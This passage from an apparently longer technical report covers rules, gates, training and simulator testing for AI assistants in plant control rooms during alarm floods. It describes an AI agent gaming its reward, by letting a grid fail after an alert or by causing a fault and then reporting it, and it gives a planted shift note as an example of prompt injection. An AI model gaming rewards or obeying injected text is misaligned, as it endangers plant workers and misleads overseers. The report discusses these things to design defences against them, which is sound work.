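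A detector based on alarm rate misses a slow upset with few alarms. In the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, key level alarms failed to alert the operators to dangerous conditions in a tower and a drum, according to Siemens. At the Buncefield oil depot later that year, a tank overflowed and caught fire after neither its level gauge nor its high-level switch alerted the operator. Missing alarms do not raise the alarm rate, so such a detector could have stayed in normal mode while the vessels filled.

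A control loop that works properly can also hide a slow upset. Suppose the outlet line of a tank is gradually clogging. The controller holds the level steady by opening the outlet valve two percentage points an hour, starting from 60 per cent. No level alarm sounds for 20 hours. Then the valve is fully open and the level starts to climb.

Early upset mode therefore needs triggers that do not depend on alarms. One could be a valve far from its usual position for the current flow. In the clogging example, a trigger at 80 per cent open would give ten hours' notice before the valve was fully open. Others could be a gap in the mass balance or a time-to-limit under 30 minutes. A stuck level gauge makes the time-to-limit unreliable, but the mass balance can still reveal the problem. These triggers will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong, but that does little harm because early upset mode mainly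 stops tips and makes the assistant ask before acting.

If the detector loses its data, the assistant should stop making changes, apply the flood limits to its messages, and show "mode unknown" on the status line.

### Flood mode as testable statements

The rules in a specification must be statements that somebody can check against a log. "Avoid distracting the operator during a flood" is a sensible aim, but it can't be tested. The rules below apply to one console in flood mode. "Spare time" means the time-to-limit minus the time the process takes to respond to a correction. The figures are starting points that a plant would adjust for its own process and operators.

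1. Flood mode starts within five seconds of the eleventh alarm in any ten minutes, and ends when the ten-minute count falls below five.
2. The assistant changes nothing in the plant.
3. The assistant shows the operator at most two unprompted messages in any ten minutes, not counting warnings of danger to people. If more than two qualify, those with the least spare time go first.
4. The first line of a message has at most 15 words and names the equipment exactly as the display does.
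5. If a detector that has been right in at least 90 per cent of past cases identifies a fault that will cause a trip, and there are at least five minutes of spare time, the operator sees a message within 20 seconds, unless statement 3 prevents it or the operator has already started to correct the fault.
6. With three to five minutes of spare time, the message goes to the shift supervisor instead. With less than three, the assistant may only warn that the trip is coming.
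7. A message disappears when the fault clears or its deadline passes.
8. The status line shows how many messages the assistant is holding.
9. The software logs every message that it shows, holds or drops, with the time and the statement that decided it.

For the tank in the earlier example, which takes four minutes to respond, statement 5 applies up to 83 per cent full. At 84 per cent, the trip is eight minutes away, which leaves four minutes beyond the tank's response time, so the assistant sends the message to the supervisor. At 86 per cent, the assistant gives only the warning of the trip.

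Statement 5 matters because most of the others are limits. An assistant that sent no messages would satisfy every limit on messages, and a team that tested only those limits would pass it. Statement 3 can conflict with statement 5 when three serious faults occur together. The specification gives statement 3 priority, so the third message waits, perhaps until it is too late for the operator to use. A plant might reasonably give statement 5 priority instead, but it should decide before an upset.

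None of the statements establishes whether a message is correct or easy to understand. People still have to judge that.

### Instructions, training and gates

Engineers can put rules like these in the text the model receives with each request, in its training, or in a gate outside the model.

Instructions are easy to write, read and change. They can also explain the purpose of a rule, which may help the model in a situation that nobody foresaw. However, they don't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. The models in Alhazmi's experiment were told to leave self-correcting disturbances alone but intervened in most of them. During an upset, the model's input also includes hundreds of alarms, trends and retrieved documents, and some of that text may read like an instruction, such as an old shift note that says "ignore level alarms on tank 4". An attacker could plant such a note, which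 is called prompt injection. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, lists prompt injection among the risks of AI in industrial plants.

Training changes the model itself, so holding back becomes its usual behaviour and does not depend on an instruction in a long input. The plant can judge the result by a measured failure rate. If the assistant breaks a rule in none of 300 independent test floods, the plant can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. This estimate holds only for floods like those in the test. The trained behaviour can fail in an unfamiliar upset, and nobody can look inside the model to read the rule it has learned. Training is also a poor way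 to set a figure that may change, since the plant should not need a new model to raise the message limit from two to three.

A software gate gives the strongest guarantee. If it checks the mode and blocks every set-point change during a flood, no such change reaches the plant, whatever the model produces. This holds only if the gate works correctly, receives the right mode, and can't be bypassed. A gate can only apply conditions that engineers can express in code, so it can enforce a 15-word limit on a message but can't reliably detect whether the message is misleading.

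A gate also cannot make the model write a message, so Statement 5 needs a backup, such as a conventional detector that sends a fixed message if the model has written nothing after 20 seconds. Klymenko's system already used fixed templates when an explanation broke its rules.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for a nuclear control room that tries to account for the operator's condition. One program simulates how long the operator will need for a procedure and where confusion is likely. Another uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. The gate combines the two estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. When the risk is high, it may only suggest actions, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

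This keeps the operator in charge, but it adds approvals when the operator is most overloaded. The error estimate can take up to 150 seconds, half the five minutes the tank's operator needs to respond in a flood. It also comes from a language model, so the gate partly depends on the kind of software it is meant to restrain. Xiao and colleagues used data from three graduate students on a reactor simulator. They report workload estimates and task times, but not how many unsafe suggestions the gate stopped.

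For an upset assistant, it makes sense to enforce the hard limits with a gate that blocks outputs, leave matters of judgement such as wording to the instructions, and use training to make violations rare. The number of blocked outputs is worth tracking. If the gate blocks something in every alarm flood, the model has not learned the rule, and one gap in the gate would let its mistakes through.

A rule placed in the instructions, the trained behaviour and the gate will fail in all three at once if they all depend on the same mode signal and that signal is wrong. The gate should therefore take its alarm count and trip signals directly from the control system, not from the assistant's summary of them.

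### Changing the rules

In process plants, management of change means reviewing a modification before anyone makes it. When alarm settings change from one operator to the next, Siemens blames a lack of such procedures. An assistant's rules could drift in the same way if each shift adjusted them to suit its own preferences.

Changes that restrict the assistant can need less review than changes that let it do more. An operator should be able to switch it off, or restrict it to answering questions, immediately and without permission, but turning it back on can require the supervisor's agreement. CISA similarly advises plants to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and to give the operator that control.

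More people should approve permanent changes to the limits. The group could reasonably be an operator, the engineer responsible for alarms and a process safety engineer. Before approving a change, they should replay recorded alarm floods under the old and new rules and look at each message that appeared, disappeared or moved. Changes that make the assistant send fewer messages need the same review as changes that make it send more, because they can remove a warning that operators rely on.

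A new version of the language model should count as a change even if the written rules stay the same, because it may follow them differently. The supplier should not be able to install one remotely without the plant's approval. CISA recommends testing AI systems away from production first, and says suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice.

Each rule also needs a recorded reason. Siemens notes that engineers are often afraid to remove an old alarm because they assume somebody had a reason for it, and recommends keeping a database of those reasons. The assistant's rules could accumulate in the same way, because after every incident someone will want to add "always warn about this", and adding a line is as easy as adding an alarm on a modern control system. The review group should ask which existing message the new one would displace in a flood.

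Finally, somebody has to tell the operators what the rules are. At Toledo, nobody had told the operators that a new level instrument read differently from the old one. If operators don't know that the assistant now holds a type of warning until after a flood, they may take the absence of that warning as a good sign.

### What standards, regulators and laws require

The assistant's rules fit naturally in the alarm philosophy, a document covered by ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. According to Siemens, this document should set out how a site classifies and prioritises alarms, how many an operator can reasonably receive, who is responsible for what, and how the site manages changes. Slaugenhaupt notes that US safety regulators and accident investigators use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark, so a plant that ignores it may have to explain why.

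If the plant treats the assistant's unprompted messages as alarms, they need rationalisation too. A team can review types of message, such as "suspected stuck valve", and record the consequence, the operator's response and the time available for each, since it cannot review every sentence a language model might write. The plant will have to write these rules in its own words, because a notice above Slaugenhaupt's article prohibits anyone from entering ISA's standards into AI tools.

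IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, requires these systems to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault there cannot compromise a trip. An assistant belongs on the control system's side, where it may read trip signals but not change them. Some plants' safety calculations count an operator's response to a particular alarm as a layer of protection. The assistant should never leave such an alarm out of a summary, and the plant should check that the assistant's messages do not delay the operator's response.

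IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, advises against AI-based fault correction in all but the least demanding safety functions. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional protection around AI controllers, but sets no requirements. Also in 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint considerations on AI, which link the care a system needs to how autonomous it is and to the consequences if it fails.

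The cybersecurity agencies' guidance is voluntary but more direct. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. They advise keeping a person involved when AI controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also advise setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. They note that most current AI technical standards suit office computing better than industrial control.

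The guidance warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may miss safety information if the AI misses it. One of its examples requires erroneous alarms to be rare and to give the operator something to act on. The guidance does not say when a correct message should wait, how many messages an operator should receive in an upset, or how the system should show that it is holding something back.

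In the European Union, the main question is whether the AI Act treats an assistant as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the three conditions for the high-risk category of critical infrastructure in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The system must be intended as a safety component, it must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or a utility that supplies electricity, gas, heat or water, and the organisation using it must be officially designated a "critical entity". An assistant at a power station may meet these conditions. Refineries and chemical plants are not on the list, but an assistant there could still be high-risk as a safety component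 of a regulated product.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition and the dates. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an assistant.

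The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For safety components of regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing an assistant's language model looks like a significant change, but the exemption does not mention that case.

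The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft guidelines, put an assistant for plant upsets close to the boundary of the high-risk category. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid and supports decisions about shutdown procedures is high-risk, but one that warns the grid control centre of a coming outage so that operators can take precautions is not. Part of the reasoning is that a false warning would not itself cause an outage. This does not address the case where an assistant fails to warn operators who are relying on it.

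## Training an assistant to hold back

Rules and gates can cap the number of messages, but the assistant still has to choose which ones to send the operator. Training can improve that choice. The closest existing example is a 2021 power grid competition that let software agents call for help a limited number of times.

### A power grid with an attention budget

Researchers at RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, organised the contest with several partner institutions. It attracted 100 participants (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*). Each agent ran a simulated grid of 36 substations through 24 separate weeks, choosing what to do every five minutes. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a power line for two to eight hours. The power then flowed through other lines, and any line overloaded for about 15 minutes also disconnected,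 which could start a cascade. The agent could reroute power by changing connections inside a substation or, at greater cost, change the output of power stations. The week ended if any customers lost supply.

An agent that expected to fail could send the operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one point of an attention budget, and an agent with less than one point could not send an alarm. The budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3, so over a long period an agent could send at most three alarms every two days. Hollifield allows a plant operator about 150 alarms a day, but each alarm in the contest involved much more work for the operator, who was expected to study the grid and prepare to step in.

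A week without a blackout earned the full 100 alarm points. A blackout cost 200 points unless the agent had sent an alarm between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand, and the ideal was 35 minutes. The paper prints a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, but its published results fit a squared term:

alarm score = 100 × [1 − (minutes away from 35 ÷ 25)²] × area factor

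The area factor was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if not. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

An invented day shows how the budget works:

| Time | Event | Budget before | What the agent does | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | A line fails and another overloads | 2.00 | Sends an alarm, then clears the overload | 1.00 |
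| 14:00 | Another line overloads | 1.50 | Sends an alarm, then clears the overload | 0.50 |
| 18:00 | A line fails and no remedy works | 0.75 | Cannot send an alarm | 0.75 |
| 18:40 | Blackout | | | |

The agent scores −200. If it had stayed quiet at 14:00, it would have had 1.75 points at 18:00 and could have sent an alarm 40 minutes before the blackout. That alarm would have scored 96 with the right area and 64 with the wrong one.

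An unneeded alarm counted against the agent only if it prevented a later alarm. A week without a blackout scored 100 however many alarms the agent had sent, and the budget stopped growing once it was full, so an agent with three points lost almost nothing by sending a needless alarm. A plant that copied the scheme should probably add a small penalty for every message. It would also need a budget that recovers within minutes, since an alarm flood may be over in half an hour.

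The best two agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The winner sent fewer alarms (0.63 a day against 0.78) but scored higher for them (51.94 against 31.17). It was unable to send an alarm 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the runner-up. In one week, the runner-up used up its alarm budget 75 minutes before its blackout, on an alarm that was too early to count. The winner kept the same grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week, and had enough budget left to warn of the blackout 20 minutes ahead.

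The winner held back by searching ahead for sequences of up to four moves that would clear an overload, and it sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up mostly reacted to overloads as they appeared. It also had a trained model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, which added a few points in its developers' tests. Most of the restraint in the contest thus came from rules and simulation rather than training.

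Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long runs. With an agent that did act, it gave one in only 10, because it used up the budget on overloads that the agent then cleared. Simulating possible line failures in advance raised the figures to 21 and 13. An agent that can fix problems has to predict whether its fix will work before it calls for help. An assistant that only advises has to predict whether the operator will cope alone, which is harder.

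The published scores imply that eight of the winners' nine valid alarms named the wrong area, but the scoring let them keep two-thirds of the points. No operator took part, and alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The contest therefore measured whether agents could foresee their own failures, but not whether a warning would have helped anyone.

### Later work on the same platform

A 2023 edition used a larger grid of 118 substations and required agents to send an alert if they expected to be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour. Artelys, one of the competing companies, reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its agent finished first on the private leaderboard for the test scenarios, with 64.96 points against 64.11 for the next agent. The second-placed agent did better at running the grid and using renewable power, but Artelys'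 agent won because of its higher alert score, 61.13 against 48.97.

These agents also hold back from acting, but mostly because of a fixed rule. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes an "activation threshold" that competitors have used since 2019. The software does nothing while every line is below a set load, and the trained part makes decisions only when a line exceeds it. Like the gate Alhazmi proposed for plants, this threshold allows action only when there is a need, which removes thousands of chances for the model to act needlessly.

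A European research project has since built an assistant called AINETUS on the platform. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the assistant's alarm functions. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the assistant is also meant to alert the operator when gaps in the data prevent it from running the grid alone. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to September 2025, describes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust but gives no results from trials with people. Other work on the platform has different aims, such as recommendations that operators can audit (*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026) and better and faster control (*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, 2026).

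### Teaching a language model to choose silence

A language model normally answers whenever it receives text, so developers first have to give it a way to say nothing. Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) did this in *DiscussLLM* with a special token that means silence. They had a language model turn questions from Yahoo! Answers into about 88,000 group discussions, each with one moment when an AI assistant makes a useful contribution, such as correcting a fact. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to produce the contribution at that moment and the silent token at all other turns.

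Before training, the model stayed silent on 81.72 per cent of the turns where it should have, and after training on 96.59 per cent. A much smaller classifier that decided only whether to speak reached 93.18 per cent and was about five times faster. These figures cover only the turns where silence was right, so a model that never spoke would score 100 per cent. The paper does not report how often the trained models failed to speak when they should have.

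Even 96.59 per cent may not be enough in a control room. An assistant that decided every five seconds whether to speak would make 720 decisions during an hour-long flood. If it wrongly spoke at 3.41 per cent of them, it would send about 25 unneeded messages. Each training discussion also contained one useful contribution. A plant's training set would need to include whole upsets in which the assistant should send no messages, or the model may learn that every upset calls for one.

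*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions rather than training to get a model to hold back. The model looks for one of eight signs that a group needs help, such as a forgotten constraint or an argument that keeps repeating itself. It chooses a type of response and speaks only if it finds a problem that the group is not already fixing. The test set has 3,244 moments from group discussions, and the model should stay silent at half of them. When GPT-5.4 was just asked to write the next reply, it spoke at every moment when it should have stayed silent. With ProACT, it spoke at 39.3 per cent of them. This comparison overstates ProACT's advantage, since the plain version apparently had no separate step for choosing silence.

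The published figures also imply that GPT-5.4 with ProACT stayed silent at about 28 per cent of the moments labelled as needing help. Another language model judged the results and accepted most of these silences because the people were already sorting out the problem.

Yang and colleagues' method for labelling their test set would suit a plant's training data. They told human reviewers that a message had to be likely to help at that moment, and that a problem in the discussion was not enough to justify speaking. Engineers could go through recorded alarm floods and mark the moments when a message would be likely to help. Marking every moment when a fault was present would train the assistant to detect faults rather than judge when to speak.

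### Rewards and penalties

Labelled examples show a model what somebody thought was right. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own choices in a simulator, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards choices that score well. The training code in Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the grid contests, includes a reward for alerts. After the opponent disconnects a line, it gives these points:

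| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had sent an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Agent had not sent an alert | +1 | −10 |

A needed alert scores 12 points more than silence, and an unneeded one scores 2 points less. Horvitz's formula therefore gives a threshold of 2 ÷ (12 + 2), so an alert is worth sending when the chance of a blackout is above about 14 per cent. The agent has to find this threshold by trial and error.

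A reward for a plant assistant needs more terms. The figures below are invented:

| Event in the simulator | Points | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A message that is right, new to the operator and in time | +4 | Rewards useful help |
| A fault that the operator misses and the assistant does not report in time | −8 | Makes silence costly when help is needed |
| An unneeded message (wrong, late or already known) | −4 | Charges for the interruption |
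| The operator follows a wrong message | −6 more | Charges for lost time and trust |
| Each message after the second in ten minutes | −2 more | Acts as an attention budget |
| A set-point change that the plant did not need | −4 | Discourages needless action |
| A trip caused by the assistant's own change | −50 | Outweighs any gain from acting |

The simulator records which fault it introduced, so it can check whether the assistant's message is correct. To test whether the message was needed, it can rerun the same upset without it. If the operator still finds the fault in time, the message was unnecessary. The same method works for set-point changes.

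The penalty for an unneeded message largely determines how talkative the assistant becomes. Call it k, and let p be the chance that a message is useful. Leaving out the last four terms, speaking scores better than silence when

4p − k(1 − p) > −8p, or p > k ÷ (12 + k)

Suppose that over several simulated floods the assistant has 100 messages it could send. Eighty of them have a 5 per cent chance of being useful, 15 have a 40 per cent chance and 5 have an 80 per cent chance, so about 14 would be useful in all. An assistant that learned the best policy for each penalty would behave like this:

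| Penalty (k) | Speaks if the chance is above | Messages sent | Useful | Unneeded | Useful ones withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 100 | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 50% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 60 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

With a penalty of 0.5, sending even the 80 weakest messages scores 4 × 4 − 76 × 0.5 = −22 points, while withholding them scores −32, so the assistant learns to send too many messages. With a penalty of 60, sending even the five best messages scores 4 × 4 − 60 = −44, which is worse than the −32 for withholding them, so the assistant learns to send none. Choosing between penalties of 4 and 12 is a trade-off, and a plant might use the lower one in calm conditions and the higher one in an alarm flood.

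A penalty that suits a well-trained assistant can teach one early in training to stay silent. At that stage, perhaps only 20 per cent of even its best messages are useful. With a penalty of 4, speaking then scores 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.4 on average and silence scores −1.6, so the model learns to stay quiet. It then gets no feedback on which messages would have helped. It therefore seems sensible to start training with labelled examples and raise the penalty gradually as the diagnoses improve.

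### Simulated operators as training partners

Reinforcement learning requires many practice runs. A real operator would need 3,000 hours to work through ten thousand upsets of 18 minutes each, the length of the runs in the formaldehyde experiment. The simulator therefore has to include a simulated operator, and the assistant will learn to suit that operator, even wherever it differs from a real one.

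In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023) built a simulated human operator for a simulated reactor and distillation column. They used ACT-R, a computer model of human attention, memory and action, and gave it 48 if-then rules for handling a disturbance. The simulated operator hears the alarm, looks for the affected reading, opens its trend, tries a valve and remembers whether it worked. It succeeded in 350 of 426 trials.

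Balaji and colleagues checked how humanlike the simulated operator was by comparing where it looked with the eye movements of about ten volunteers. Both moved their gaze between the trend display and the correct valve control more often while correcting the fault than while diagnosing it. How often they did so differed, partly because people also look around the screen at random. The simulated operator's gaze followed much the same pattern in the trials it failed, so looking in the right places is weak evidence that it decides as people do. The volunteers had also read beforehand what the fault would be and which valve to move, and each trial contained only one fault, so the comparison provides little evidence about how people search for a cause in an alarm flood.

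Language models can also play operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used them to simulate the control room crews in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The simulated crews met every criterion for matching the historical record in 43.5 per cent of usable runs for Three Mile Island and 52.6 per cent for Chernobyl. Every failed run fell short on one measure, the share of wrong procedural decisions, which a language model scored erratically.

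In every run, however, a hidden moderator that knew the history steered the simulated crews. Most often, it had to stop them from interpreting the situation better than the real crews had by that point. The operators at Three Mile Island held on to a wrong diagnosis for 138 minutes, and the language models tended to drop it sooner. An assistant that trained with these simulated operators would learn that people usually find the fault by themselves, so it would probably stay silent too often with real operators.

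One safeguard is to train the assistant with many different simulated operators. Some could read messages late, some could follow every suggestion, and others could ignore advice that seems to conflict with the procedure, as several volunteers did in the formaldehyde experiment. Reaction times measured in such experiments could set the range of simulated reaction times. The assistant would then be less likely to depend on one operator's habits, even if no single simulated operator were realistic.

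### Reward hacking and unfamiliar plants

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The alert reward in Grid2Op leaves some room for it, because a blackout after an alert earns 2 points, while surviving without an alert earns only 1. A bonus point for finishing the run and the points from later line failures mostly cancel this advantage. But an agent that predicted a risk of a later blackout without an alert, which scores −10, could still gain by sending an alert and letting the grid fail now. Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures by the two best agents in 2021 and saw none. Those agents could not gain by failing deliberately, since a week without a blackout already earned the maximum alarm score.

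A plant assistant could exploit its reward in less dramatic ways. It might wait until a fault was obvious to be certain its message was right, or send a message so vague that some fault would always fit it. If it could also change set points, it might cause a small fault and then earn points for reporting it. Engineers can easily prevent some of this by requiring messages to name the equipment and leave enough time to act, and by giving no points for reporting faults the assistant caused. They should still read a sample of the highest-scoring runs, because they are unlikely to think of every loophole in advance.

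Good behaviour learned from a reward may also fail to carry over to another plant. In the 2023 grid contest, organisers took agents trained on a simple simulator and tested them on a more realistic one. The Artelys agent's score fell modestly, from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after some retraining. This part of the contest did not score alerts, so it does not show whether their timing carried over.

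Timing may well transfer less easily than control, because it depends on how well the assistant judges its own chance of being right. Suppose the 15 messages in the middle group above are useful only 15 per cent of the time at a new plant, instead of 40. The assistant would still send them, but only about two would be useful instead of six, and at a penalty of 4 it should have withheld them all. Training on many simulated plants with different equipment and alarm limits should help, as should giving the model quantities that mean the same thing at every plant, such as the time-to-limit. Staff at the new plant would still have to check the assistant's estimates against the plant's own faults.

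### What has been tried on a process plant

The attention budget and the alert reward come from simulated power grids, and the work on choosing silence comes from written discussions. Balaji and colleagues' simulated operator ran a simulated process plant, but they designed it to help train people, and it received no messages from an assistant. The formaldehyde experiment also used trial-and-error training on a simulated process plant, but only to choose a setting, not to decide when to show it. Alhazmi's models were instructed to leave the plant alone but were not trained to do so.

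The Tennessee Eastman simulator would be a reasonable place to start. Alhazmi's no-action scenarios could train the assistant to stay silent, and the scenarios that end in a trip could train it to speak. The setup still lacks a simulated operator who can face many alarms at once and sometimes misread them.

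## Testing the assistant in simulators

An assistant that did well in training may only have learned the quirks of one simulator or one simulated operator, so it needs testing on upsets it has not practised and with real people. A computer can run thousands of upsets without real operators, while a trial with control room crews may cover only a few dozen, so no single test is enough. A sensible programme starts by replaying recorded alarm floods, moves on to closed-loop simulation and trials with crews, and ends with running the assistant silently beside a live plant.

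### From recorded floods to a live plant

In a replay, engineers feed the assistant the data from a past alarm flood at the original pace and log every message it generates. The log shows whether the assistant would have found the fault, how early, and how many other messages it would have sent. Replays cost little to run, and real recordings contain chattering alarms and missing signals, which simulators tend not to reproduce.

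However, a recording does not change in response to the assistant. Suppose the assistant names the stuck outlet valve when the tank is 82 per cent full, and the operator in the real event found it at 87. The replay can show that the warning came five minutes earlier, but not whether the operator would have read or believed it. After 87 per cent, the data reflect the operator's own correction, so later messages are hard to score. Engineers should also test the assistant on different alarm floods from the ones they used to adjust it. Alhazmi did this in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* by developing the prompt on a separate pilot set.

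In closed-loop simulation, a plant model responds to each action, so the next readings show its effects. Alhazmi's test of this kind showed that several harmless-looking actions could together empty a vessel, which a replay could not have shown. Engineers can also simulate faults that nobody would cause in a working plant. The accuracy of the results depends on the plant model and, if the assistant gives advice, on the simulated operator.

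A language model that plays the operator should be checked against people. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents get information from the people they work for, found that a model given only background notes and instructions did not answer the way people do. The researchers recorded 19 people playing the operator in 79 sessions and used the records to build a more realistic simulated operator. If an operator rejects a plan and gives the missing fact, the agent can correct the plan without asking a question. A simulated operator who always explained a refusal could therefore hide an assistant's failure to ask. A plant could record its own operators in training sessions to see how often they explain a refusal.

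Trials with crews show whether people notice the assistant's messages, understand them and act on them. But these trials are too expensive to run often enough to measure rare failures, and the crews know they are in no real danger.

During silent running, the assistant reads live plant data and decides what to say, but its messages go to a log instead of the console. It has to cope with real instrument faults, maintenance work and long quiet nights, so this stage gives the most realistic count of unneeded messages. Silent running cannot show how the messages would have changed what operators did.

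Mermer and colleagues plan to keep similar records for their assistant at CERN. They intend to log operators' commands, compare them with the assistant's recommendations, and let operators mark each recommendation as correct, partially correct or incorrect. In silent running, operators could mark them after their shift. The assistant may be wrong even when it agrees with the operator, because both may have relied on the same false reading.

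The plant also has to decide beforehand what happens if the silent assistant detects a danger nobody has noticed. It seems best to send any warning that people are in danger straight to the shift supervisor, even though this slightly spoils the test.

### Desktop models, control-room replicas and test rigs

Desktop plant models such as the Tennessee Eastman process are the cheapest simulators. They calculate flows, temperatures and reactions but have no realistic console, so they suit closed-loop tests with a simulated operator.

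Simplified control rooms add screens and a human operator. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) describe research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where they work. One of its simulators, Rancor Microworld, runs on a desktop workstation and shows several reactor units with simplified controls and digital procedures. Volunteers can learn a simplified console fairly quickly, which makes recruitment easier, but finding things on it is easier than in a real control room. The formaldehyde simulator, also a simplified control room, had 80 possible alarms, while the offshore platform that OE Digital described had over 10,000.

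A control-room replica reproduces the consoles at full size. The NRC has one at its training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, with touchscreens and display panels laid out like a real control room. Replicas are often driven by a full-scope simulator, which models all the main systems of a plant. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) connects a full-scope reactor simulator to a virtual 3D plant. Users can train an AI model on the simulator's data and then run it in simulated scenarios, including pre-programmed malfunctions.

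*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a small-scale test rig with real equipment and an assistant built on GPT-4o that read 31 measurements at once. The assistant correctly explained that the power output was zero, despite nonzero electrical readings, because the control rods were fully inserted. It also flagged faulty readings such as negative flow rates. Simple software could catch those too, so they are a much easier test than a stuck valve that shows as open.

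Suppliers have begun to link assistants to training simulators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced a collaboration in October 2026. Nuclearn plans to use simulator data for operator decision support and to explore many scenarios. The announcement includes no results.

### How nuclear regulators validate a control room

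The nuclear industry has the most developed method for testing a control room with crews. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* describes how the regulator's staff should review a company's tests. The final test, integrated system validation, checks whether the equipment, software, procedures and people can together run the plant safely. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) notes that this is stricter than ordinary validation because the product has to work with everything around it.

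This reasoning also applies to an assistant. *Integrated System Validation*, the 1997 study by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues behind much of the method, argues that reliable components do not guarantee a reliable system, because performance depends on how they work together. An accurate assistant and a competent crew can still do badly together if the assistant's messages arrive while the crew is on the phone.

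O'Hara and colleagues list four conditions for drawing conclusions about a real plant from a simulator test. The simulator, people and events must represent the real ones. The measures must cover the performance that matters. The test procedure must not itself produce the result. Finally, the statistics must justify generalizing from the few runs observed to the many that will follow.

The NRC turns these conditions into detailed requirements. The people who run the validation must not have helped to design the system. The simulator must include displays and procedures that the scenario does not need, since operators in a real plant have to ignore them too. It must also deliver information with the same delays as the plant. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and the company may not pick its best crews. Participants train until their performance stops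 changing, but do not practise the test scenarios.

The NRC asks companies to balance scenarios across crews rather than assign them at random, because with only a few crews, random assignment could easily give one crew all the hard ones. Suppose three crews each face a slow upset, a double fault and a false reading. Crew A takes them in that order, crew B starts with the double fault and ends with the slow upset, and crew C starts with the false reading and ends with the double fault. Each scenario then comes first, second and third exactly once. To test an assistant, each crew should also work both with and without it, on different but equally hard upsets.

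Before the trial, the company must state which measures will be used to judge whether the design passes and which will only help explain the result. It must resolve any problem found with a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. For an assistant, missed warnings and limit violations could be pass/fail measures, while workload and eye movements could help explain the result.

The NRC recommends this kind of validation for changes to an existing control room that alter operators' tasks or workload, which an assistant is likely to do. It does not regulate refineries and chemical plants, but they can use the same method. They could also base the depth of the review on how novel the design is and how much safety depends on people, as Morrow and Hughes Green describe for new reactors. An assistant that only finds procedures would then need a much smaller trial than one that changes set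 points.

### Scenarios that test restraint as well as help

If every test contains a fault, an assistant that always speaks will look good. The NRC warns companies against choosing too many scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to end well. The scenarios below use the tank from earlier examples where possible.

| Scenario | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| No response needed | The level rises to 86 per cent, then falls as the controller opens the outlet valve | Send nothing and change nothing |
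| Slow upset, few alarms | The outlet line clogs over 20 hours | Report the unusual valve position hours before the valve is fully open |
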